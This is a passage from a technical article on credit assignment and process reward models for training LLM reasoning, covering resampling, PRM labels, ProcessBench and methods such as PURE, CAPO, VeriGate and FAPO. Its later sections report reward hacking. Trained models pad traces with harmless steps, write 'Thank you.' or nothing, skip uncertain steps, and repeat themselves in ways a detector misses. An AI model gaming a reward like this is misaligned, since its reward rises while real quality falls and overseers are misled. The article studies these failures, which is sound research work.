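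For longer traces, they arrange the samples in a tree. The model writes several first segments, continues each in several ways, and so on. For example, a tree with four branches at each of three levels ends in 64 answers but contains only 84 segments, as much text as 28 separate traces. Each first segment has 16 of those answers below it and each second segment has four, so the same answers help estimate values at both levels. However, the 16 answers below a first segment aren't independent, because each group of four continues the same second segment.

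Guo and colleagues report that separate continuations gave accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points higher than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K, and that the tree gave accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They measured the MATH500 gain with limits of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. These limits favor a model that reaches its answers in fewer tokens, so some of the gain may reflect shorter solutions.

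Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score each step without sampling continuations. After each step, they compute the probability the model would assign to the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. A step earns credit only if it raises this probability above its previous high, so the model can't earn credit by lowering the probability and then restoring it.

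Training combined this reward with an outcome reward and some imitation of the model's own correct traces. The resulting 3B models beat GRPO on all eight test sets, by 2.2 points on GSM8K and by up to 11 points on others. Each result comes from a single training run, and the imitation may account for part of the gain.

The score can also misjudge how useful a step is. Writing "y = 50 − x" may not make a model more likely to answer 625 immediately, even though it makes the model more likely to get there in a few more lines. A lucky guess of 625 in the first line, meanwhile, could earn nearly all the credit.

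### Whose success rate?

Resampling from the model being trained makes each step's credit less noisy but doesn't change its average. On average, an outcome reward already pushes each step in proportion to its advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that adding the model's own step advantages to the reward therefore leads to the same update as the outcome reward alone.

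An alternative is to measure how much a step helps a different policy, called the prover. A step earns a bonus if the prover is more likely to finish the solution correctly after the step than before it. This can reward good steps in a trace that later fails, including on problems where the model's own success rate stays close to zero at every step.

The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any point and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so in both cases nearly every step gets zero. To get a moderately stronger prover, they let the model make K attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose one possible step leaves the model with a success rate of 0.1 and another leaves it with 0.3:

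| Attempts by the prover | Success after the first step | Success after the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The difference between the two steps is clearest with four attempts. In experiments where a small model built solutions by choosing among candidate steps, provers with four attempts also worked better than those with two or 32.

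The bonus also has to be the change in the success rate, not the success rate itself. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's success rate, the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. If the prover solves a problem 90 percent of the time, it will still do so after a harmless rephrasing, so each rephrasing earns a reward of 0.9. If the reward were the change in the success rate, each rephrasing would earn zero.

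Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, while rewarding success rates can favor a worse one. For a written trace, advantages have this property because the changes in the prover's success rate add up to the final reward minus the success rate at the start, and that starting rate is the same for every trace on the question.

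For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the prover's advantages, so they didn't have to run new continuations for every step. With this bonus, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters ended up over 7 percent more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and learned about six times as fast. The 2B model was the best prover for both, so a prover can help a stronger model.

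### Replacing the first error

On very hard problems, resampling may assign almost no blame even to a clear mistake. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 Olympiad-level problems that the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. The model succeeded 0.073 percent of the time when it resumed from just before the first error in a failed trace, and 0.071 percent of the time when it resumed from just after. The error made almost no difference because the model was nearly certain to fail anyway.

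In Intervention Training (January 2026), a method by Yang and colleagues, the model compares its failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes a replacement for that step. It can often do this even if it can't solve the problem, because comparing two texts is easier than finding a solution. Yang and colleagues discarded the few replacements that contained the final answer.

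When the model continued from the replacement step, its success rate rose to 1.56 percent. It solved 80 of the 334 problems at least once, compared with 29 when it continued from the original error. When it wrote the replacement without seeing the reference solution, the success rate was only 0.17 percent.

The reported 22-fold rise in success rate, from 0.071 to 1.56 percent, may be too large. The paper describes 32 continuations per problem. With that many, solving 29 of 334 problems at least once requires a success rate of at least 0.27 percent, well above the reported 0.071 percent. Either the rates include more continuations than the paper describes, or the rise was less than sixfold. The increase from 29 to 80 solved problems is more reliable evidence.

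Yang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the correct part of each failed trace, followed by the replacement step. This gives positive credit to correct steps that GRPO would have penalized, and there can be many of them because the first error often comes late in a trace. They left out the rest of the successful solution because including it nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve, they suspect by making the model explore fewer alternatives. After the imitation stage, they trained the model with GRPO.

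On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, which are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the original model scored 11.7 percent, the model trained with GRPO alone scored 23.5 percent, and the final model scored 25.6 percent. Intervention Training therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 14-point gain, which is less than one problem. Averaged over all four test sets, its advantage over GRPO alone was 3 points.

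The benefit was clearer on the hard training problems, where the average reward reached 28.8 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for GRPO alone. So the method helps a model learn from problems it had been failing, but much less of the improvement carries over to new problems.

### Restarting from a failed trace

A model can also look for its first error without a reference solution. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO). The model reads one of its failed traces, written as a series of separate thoughts, and names the first wrong thought. It then writes four new continuations from just before that thought.

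These continuations form their own GRPO group, and training applies only to the text after the restart. Every token in a continuation still gets the same advantage, so SRPO doesn't measure each step separately. But the four continuations share the same beginning, so any difference in their results must come from what follows.

A second method, Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), is the same except that it restarts from a random thought. Suppose only a fraction p of the points in the model's traces offer a substantially better next step. For an idealized version of this comparison, Samanta and colleagues prove that restarting only from those points multiplies the number of samples needed by p². If p is 0.1, the learner needs a hundredth as many samples, and the guaranteed improvement per update is about five times as large. This assumes a reliable way to identify those points.

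They trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, on 400 Olympiad problems, with about eight traces per question for each method. RRPO did about as well as GRPO. SRPO scored highest on seven of ten test sets with Qwen and six with OLMo. The tree version of Segment Policy Optimization, which had beaten GRPO in its own paper, did about as well as GRPO with Qwen.

Qwen didn't improve on Olympiad problems like those used for training. It scored 26.0 percent before training, 25.0 percent after GRPO and 25.5 percent after SRPO. The large gains came in other subjects, such as materials science, where SRPO scored 39.3 percent and GRPO 29.4 percent. Better credit for mathematical steps doesn't obviously explain these gains, and some of the improvement may come from something more general, such as how the model presents its answers. The scores on several test sets also varied widely among the three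 training runs.

The programming results are easier to interpret. On 383 problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO learned two to three times as fast as GRPO and RRPO and reached a higher final pass rate. Training and testing used the same problems, but with different test cases for the code.

Samanta and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the errors. About half the time, SRPO restarted at or before the first error, so the part it kept had no errors. In those cases, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when SRPO restarted after the first error. Some of this gap may arise because a model finds its errors more easily on problems where they are also easier to fix. Still, the gap and RRPO's failure to improve on GRPO suggest that choosing where to resample matters more than resampling itself.

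### Useful steps can still be wrong

With enough continuations, resampling removes most of the noise in step credit, so a step that doesn't affect the chance of success, such as the algebra in the decorative fence trace, gets credit close to zero. Resampling also works well when the model recovers from a mistake. The mistake gets negative credit if it lowers the chance of success, and the sentence that identifies the mistake gets positive credit.

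But a step can get zero credit even if the model uses it. Suppose a model always solves the fence problem by working through the algebra. If researchers cut its trace just before "y = 50 − x", it will write the equation again and succeed, so the equation gets zero credit even though the answer depends on it. Resampling measures whether a step is better than what the model would otherwise have written, so a necessary step gets no credit if the model would always write it. To test whether the model uses a step, researchers have to alter the step instead of resampling it.

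Resampling still rewards invalid steps that lead to right answers, such as the false claim about squares. Setlur and colleagues accept this, arguing that step rewards should help a model find right answers and that the model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps along the way. That is reasonable if right answers are the only goal, but rewarding invalid steps won't produce reasoning that a reader can trust.

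To penalize mistaken steps that make a correct final answer more likely, training needs a separate judgment of whether each step is valid. Resampled success rates don't measure validity, even when researchers use them as labels to train a process reward model.

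## How are models trained to judge single steps?

Researchers train a process reward model (PRM) on reasoning traces in which every step has a label, usually "correct" or "incorrect". What the PRM learns depends on where the labels come from. Labels from people who check the logic reflect whether a step is valid, while labels from resampling reflect whether it is useful. The term "PRM" covers models trained on either kind.

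### The first PRMs

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the PRM in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70B model and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Annotators compared each trace with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. For comparison, the researchers also trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which learned to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right.

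Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4 percent of its right answers, compared with 14.0 percent for the best earlier result. That drop doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the earlier result came from a different model and the best system used an ORM and training on solutions written by people. In a closer comparison, a model trained on those solutions wrote 96 attempts at each problem, and a reward model chose one. The error rate was 4.4 percent with the ORM and 3.5 percent with the PRM, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between raters. A model trained on final answers instead of written solutions had an error rate of 12.4 percent, even when an ORM chose among its attempts.

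The ORM's judgments also matched the human step labels more often (85 percent) than they matched the outcome labels it was trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that the result might not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers, as they do in competition problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with models built on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. Annotators rated each step positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM was trained only on the steps up to the first error. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

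They tested the PRM by best-of-N selection. A model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities to score each solution, and chose the solution with the highest score. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting (taking the most common answer) at every number of solutions tested. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM got 72.9 percent right, the ORM 63.8 percent and majority voting 61.3 percent.

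In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions and varied only the labels, which came from the large PRM instead of people. Step labels again worked best. This is stronger evidence for step labels than the main result, which compared a PRM and an ORM trained on different data.

The experiment used the PRM to select finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it couldn't show whether that model would learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. Best-of-N also checks only the final answer, so a PRM's choice counts as correct even when it is a flawed positive.

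### Labels from resampling

Human labels are expensive, and the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues found that even trained annotators often disagree about where the first error is. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced annotators with resampling. They had a model write eight continuations from each step and labelled the step good if at least one reached the right answer. They define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which measures whether the step is useful rather than whether it is valid.

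On 160 grade-school steps that they also labelled by hand, the automatic labels were 86 percent accurate with four continuations. Accuracy then fell as they added more. The labelling rule explains why. If the success rate after a step is p, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an invalid step leaves the model with a 10 percent chance of success. The step gets a good label 34 percent of the time with four continuations, 57 percent with eight, and over 99 percent with 64. On hard problems, valid steps can get bad labels. If the success rate after a valid step is only 5 percent, all eight continuations fail 66 percent of the time.

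Even a stricter rule that required seven successes out of eight would usually miss the false claim about squares. The model succeeds nine times in ten after writing the claim, so the claim would pass 81 percent of the time. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a range of thresholds in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose.

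### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests step judgments against human labels. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade-school to Olympiad level. The judge must name the first wrong step or declare that every step is correct. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. If a is the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and b is its accuracy on solutions without one, the score is

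F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

A judge that passes everything has a = 0 and scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7B model on labels from different sources. They tested each version on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
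| A stronger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Resampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Resampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at detecting errors and used the least data. The comparison between the judge and resampling is the best controlled, because those two PRMs learned from the same solutions.

The first three rows are in the opposite order on best-of-eight selection, though the differences are small and majority voting, at 66.2 percent, beat all four PRMs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a PRM can lose points on this test by correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. This may also help explain why Math-Shepherd found its labels better than PRM800K for selecting solutions, although the paper attributed the result to having more data and labelling solutions more like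 the ones it tested.

ProcessBench includes 521 flawed positives, which show more directly what resampled labels miss. The next table gives the percentage of first errors that two of these PRMs found, first for all solutions with an error, then for flawed positives alone. It leaves out the grade-school set, which has only seven flawed positives.

| Problem set | Human labels, all errors | Human labels, flawed positives | Math-Shepherd labels, all errors | Math-Shepherd labels, flawed positives |
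|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.0 | 50.0 | 18.9 | 9.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7 | 31.7 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8 | 28.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The PRM trained on human labels found errors about equally often whether or not the final answer was right. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found few errors overall. In flawed solutions that still reached the right answer, it found errors at no more than slightly over half its overall rate. We would expect this from labels that mark a step as correct whenever the model can still reach the right answer from it.

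### A stronger model as judge

A strong language model can also label steps by reading them and judging directly whether they are valid, but a PRM trained on those labels also learns the labeling model's mistakes. *SCAN* (2025) describes this approach as distilling the large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reduced some of these mistakes by voting. A 32B model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. The majority labels matched the researchers' own on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check. A 14B PRM trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, up from 63.9 with labels from single checks. Voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next, but not false claims that the 32B model overlooks every time.

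The judge in ScalePRM didn't see the correct answer. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the answer but had it check each solution only once, the resulting PRM scored 66.4, higher than with a single check without the answer. The answer helped overall, but they found that it also led the judge to accept flawed steps in solutions with right answers and to reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

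Zhang and colleagues combined a judge with resampling and kept only the solutions where both placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60 percent of the data, yet a PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the resampled labels. The filter removes mistakes that only one method makes. It can't mark the error in a flawed positive like the lucky fence trace, because resampling finds no error there. The filter discards such a trace if the judge finds the error, and otherwise keeps it with every step labelled correct.

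### Labels from final answers alone

PRIME, a training method from 2025, needs neither step labels nor extra continuations. It uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which starts with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as a reference. The other learns to predict whether traces have right answers, using this score:

score of a trace = log(probability from the trained copy ÷ probability from the reference copy)

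This score is a sum of one term per token, like the log-probability in the policy gradient, so a step's score is the sum of the terms for its tokens. For example, if the trained copy gives a sentence a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.1, the sentence scores log 2, or about 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME keeps updating the trained copy on new traces and their outcomes, then combines its step scores with the outcome reward.

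The step scores add up exactly to the trace's total, but a high-scoring step need not be valid. Training fixes only the total, so a false claim that often appears in successful traces can earn a high score. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further improvement from adding Math-Shepherd's step labels. Those labels may mostly repeat what the model had already learned about what leads to right answers.

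*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that trains a judge to check a solution in writing, label each step, and predict whether the final answer is right. The judge earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then gives every token of the judge's response the same advantage, so the step labels get credit only because they appear in the same response as a correct prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4B reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2.

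The judge could already check steps before this training, and the reward reinforced this checking because careful checks tend to produce better predictions. But when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its outcome predictions improved quickly while its score on ProcessBench, which tests step checking, peaked early and then fell. They suspect the model had learned a shortcut for spotting wrong answers.

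Flawed positives can also push the training in the wrong direction. If the judge marks the false claim about squares as wrong and therefore predicts a wrong answer, it gets no reward, because 625 is right. If it misses the error and predicts a right answer, it gets the reward. It could also mark the claim as wrong and still predict a right answer, but the reward would be the same as for missing the error.

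### Scores or written checks?

Many PRMs output only a score for each step. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. These PRMs can score a whole solution in one pass. PRMs that write out a check before scoring need far more computation. In the TIPS experiments, written checks averaged about 1,830 tokens, compared with 48 when the same model gave only labels.

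The written check was essential for TIPS. The model that gave only labels started at 47.5 on ProcessBench and gained 0.7 points from training, while the version with a written check started at 63.8 and gained 13.9. But Rahman and colleagues' PRM scored slightly higher when it learned to give only verdicts (67.5) than when it also learned to explain them (65.7), although the version that explained its verdicts worked better as a reward for training. The results may differ because their PRMs learned step labels directly from a stronger judge, whereas TIPS has no step labels to copy.

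*StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step, but takes its labels from final answers. Even if it reasons carefully, a judge that learns to predict these labels very accurately will have learned which steps help reach the correct answer, including invalid ones.

### How accurate are step judges now?

The TIPS paper includes one of the most recent comparisons on ProcessBench. These are some of its average F1 scores:

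| Model | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Resampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, implicit scores of the kind PRIME uses | Final answers | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Resampling and a judge | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted as a judge | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final answers | 85.2 |
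| o1-mini | None, prompted as a judge | 87.9 |

The models differ in size, age and training data, so the table can't be used to rank the sources of labels. The highest score is from o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model with no special training as a PRM. The comparison leaves out the strongest reasoning models of September 2026, which may do better.

However, another paper from that month, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), found that a PRM trained on automatically generated labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The best results came from a model trained with large-scale step supervision. The success of TIPS may therefore depend on its written checks and on a base model that already checks steps well.

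Accuracy is lower outside mathematics. TIPS also trained judges for AI agents, which use tools over several turns. Its best judge identified the first error 49.1 percent of the time on average, up from 43.7 percent before training. TIPS suggests that agents often fail because they leave out an action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly invalid step to find.

ProcessBench also provides little information about how well a judge evaluates steps after the first error. A judge can score 100 without being able to recognize when a model later corrects its mistake, as reasoning models often do in long traces.

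### Why a perfect judge would pass the decorative trace

A PRM's only input is the question and the text, so it must give the same scores to the sound fence trace and the decorative one, which match word for word. Better labels wouldn't change this, because the difference is inside the network that generated the text. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

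A judge can detect that one line refers to another, as when the multiplication takes its 25 from the line about the peak, but it can't determine whether the model relied on that line. It can also find a false line without being able to determine whether the answer depended on it.

Resampled labels also fail to distinguish the decorative trace from the sound one, even though they come from running a model. All eight continuations from any point in the decorative trace reach 625, so every step gets the highest label. Every step of the sound trace gets the same label if its model always solves the problem. To tell the two traces apart, researchers still have to alter the text and rerun the model that wrote it.

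## What happens when step judgments become rewards?

A PRM that works well on finished solutions can fail as a reward, because training changes the solutions it has to score. The PRM has no influence on what the model writes in a best-of-N test, but training makes any kind of text that the PRM overrates more common. Suppose one trace in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the PRM miss nearby mistakes. The phrase hardly affects the PRM's benchmark score. But traces with the phrase tend to get high rewards, so after enough updates most traces may contain it, and the PRM will then be wrong most of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stays flat or falls.

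In the R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels are difficult to scale. Finally, they thought a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it would take extra compute and complicate training. They did find PRMs useful for choosing among finished answers.

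Researchers at other large developers have kept working on step rewards. Ding and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, reported later in 2025 that a small judge added less than 20 percent to training time, which weakens the objection about extra computation. They still call reward hacking the main algorithmic problem with using such judges in large-scale training.

### Paying by the step

Reward hacking can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a perfect judge gives one point for each valid step, and the reward is the total. A sound fence trace with four steps earns 4 points. If the model adds six valid but unnecessary lines like "A rectangle has four right angles", it earns 10 points for the same answer, even though the judge scored every step correctly.

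*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero. An extra harmless line can't raise the minimum, so padding doesn't increase the credit.

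In practice, the method still sums the scores, but first multiplies each one by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores. The table shows the paper's example from a real training run, with fairly mild weights and no baseline. The first three steps only plan the solution.

| Step | PRM score | Push with the sum | Push with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
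| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the plain sum, the model becomes more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution. With the weighted sum, every step loses some credit, and step 5, the first wrong one, loses the most.

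Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the plain sum, training of the 7B mathematics model collapsed at step 25, even when they also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the model's average score on five test sets had dropped to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum and no answer checks, the model reached 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for training on answers alone. It also needed about 30 percent as many training steps as answer-only training to reach the same accuracy on MATH500.

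But the minimum only delayed the hacking. At training step 270, the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising, and the same thing eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model had learned to write things like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM scores each step from the text so far, so its score can't reflect that no solution will follow. The minimum probably contributes too, because leaving out a risky step doesn't lower the reward.

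Ding and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and to skip the uncertain ones, which were the ones most worth checking. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled.

Checking answers for a tenth of the problems made training with the minimum more stable, and the 7B mathematics model trained this way averaged 53.3 percent across five problem sets. Nearly all of its advantage came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two versions scored 60 percent. On the other four sets, all three versions averaged between 45 and 46 percent. The combination also beat training on answers alone by 3 to 4 points with the other two models, so it probably helps, but less than the 53.3 percent average would suggest.

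Answer checks don't prevent every kind of collapse, either. In another run that combined both rewards, Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's share. At training step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive traces that still ended in right answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these traces no reward for their answers didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

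### Keeping the answer in charge

Several later methods keep the step judgments but limit how far they can outweigh the correctness of the final answer. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks a general-purpose language model to list the wrong steps in a trace. To reduce false alarms, it can repeat the check and count a step as wrong only if all the checks, or at least half of them, flag it. In the paper's example settings, each token gets 2 points if the trace's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tokens in wrong steps then lose 1 point, so a wrong step in a trace with a right answer still gets more per token than a valid step in a trace with a wrong answer.

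In the lucky fence trace, the false claim about squares gets 1 point and the other lines get 2. If trainers subtract the group's average, the claim gains credit when most attempts fail and loses credit when most succeed. In both cases, the valid lines still score 1 point more than the claim.

Xie and colleagues found that when they made the penalty for wrong steps too large relative to the reward for a correct answer, responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. The model had learned to write long runs of easy, correct steps. They report that when they weighted the answer more heavily, CAPO beat the supervised and reinforcement learning methods they compared it with on four mathematics and three general test sets. Their models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

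*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only when every trace in a group fails. The answers in such a group give GRPO no learning signal, so the PRM has none to override. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO.

The table below shows a 1.5B model's average accuracy over six mathematics test sets, calculated from the paper's results. For comparison, GRPO averaged 24.8 percent and Dr. GRPO 26.6 percent.

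| How the PRM's scores become credit | PRM always on | PRM only when all traces fail |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole trace | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The restriction made the biggest difference. Both versions did worse than GRPO without it. Once it was in place, giving each step separate credit added only about 1 point. The paper reports improvements of about 20 percent for the 1.5B model and 12 percent for a 7B model, but these are averages of relative gains. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points with the 1.5B model and 1.6 with the 7B model, and about two thirds of the 3.0-point gain came from a single test set.

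VeriGate also brings back the plain sum. In an all-failed group, a step's credit is based on its own PRM score plus all later scores, compared with the average of these sums across the group. If the scores are never negative, the sums shrink as the trace goes on. Four steps that each score 0.5 have sums of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first two could gain credit and the last two lose it even though the PRM rated them equally. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group has no effect, but this doesn't rule out padding, which adds more to some sums than to others. In their experiments, these sums still worked better than each step's score alone, perhaps because the model never trained on them for long without an answer check.

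Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the connection to the answer into the reward model. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, estimates h, the probability that a step makes the right answer unreachable when it was still reachable before. The reward for the step is

log(1 − h)

Suppose three steps have h values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Their rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.22, which add up to −0.38. This is the logarithm of 0.68, the estimated probability that the trace ends in the right answer. No reward can be above zero, so a harmless extra step earns nothing.

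The reward model learns from the step labels in Math-Shepherd's dataset and from whether each trace reached the right answer. It can guide reinforcement learning without an answer key. In that setting, training with it reportedly matched the accuracy of training on checked answers, while other reward models gave higher and higher scores as accuracy fell. When it guided a search through partial solutions on MATH500, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 candidates, accuracy reached 64.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for the best alternative.

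None of this helps with the false claim about squares. An ideal version of this reward model would not penalize the claim, because 625 is still reachable after it.

### When should a flawed trace lose credit?

Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, penalizes invalid steps through a single verdict on the whole trace. A sound trace with the right answer earns +1, a trace that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning (a "flawed positive") earns 0, and a trace with a wrong answer earns −1. GRPO then subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as usual.

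For example, a group of two sound, two flawed and four wrong traces has a mean reward of (2 − 4) ÷ 8 = −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so each flawed trace gets an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.83 = +0.30. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is +0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so each flawed trace gets −0.71. Because a flawed trace earns 0, its advantage is positive when the mean is negative, and becomes negative once sound traces outnumber wrong ones.

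| Sound, flawed and wrong traces | Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Flawed, with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 7 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 2, 2 and 4 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.00 |
| 5, 2 and 1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | +0.38 |
| 6, 2 and 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | – | 0 |

The last row shows a clear improvement on ordinary GRPO. FAPO can keep removing flaws from questions the model already answers correctly every time.

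FAPO makes no difference in the first row, where a flawed trace is the only success in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that trace exactly as much credit as a sound one would have received. Such groups come from hard questions, where flawed reasoning is most common. Ding and colleagues intend this leniency because they see flawed positives as stepping stones to sound solutions. But if the model never finds a sound solution to some kind of question, FAPO will keep reinforcing the flawed one.

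Running Qwen3-32B on every trace would have been too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4B judge on its labels. They kept a label only if Qwen3-32B placed the first error at the same step three times in a row. They rewarded the 4B judge for deciding correctly whether a trace was flawed, and reduced the reward if it placed the error too far from the labelled step. On a human-labelled benchmark of flawed positives, the judge found 91 percent of the flawed traces, and 87.5 percent of its flags were right. Overall, it scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B.

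The 32B model trained with FAPO scored 42.4 percent on the 2024 AIME and 33.5 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38.9 and 29.5 percent for ordinary outcome training. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 16 to 7 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 11 to 2 percent on the 2025 AIME, but only from 46 to 42 percent on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

It isn't clear that leniency produces a better model in the end. In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers from the start. Accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended well above that of ordinary training. They also varied the reward for flawed traces when training a 7B model:

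| Reward for a flawed positive | Final score |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary outcome reward) | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 0 (FAPO's default) | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 39.6 |

The harshest penalty in this comparison worked best, so leniency may mainly speed up early training, though a model that starts with very few sound traces might need it more. (The paper lists 1/3 and −1/3 as penalties, but they match its formula only as rewards.)

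FAPO uses one judgment per trace instead of rewarding individual steps, so every token in a trace still gets the same advantage. If the lucky fence trace loses credit, the correct division 100 ÷ 4 = 25 loses as much as the false claim.

### Grading against a rubric

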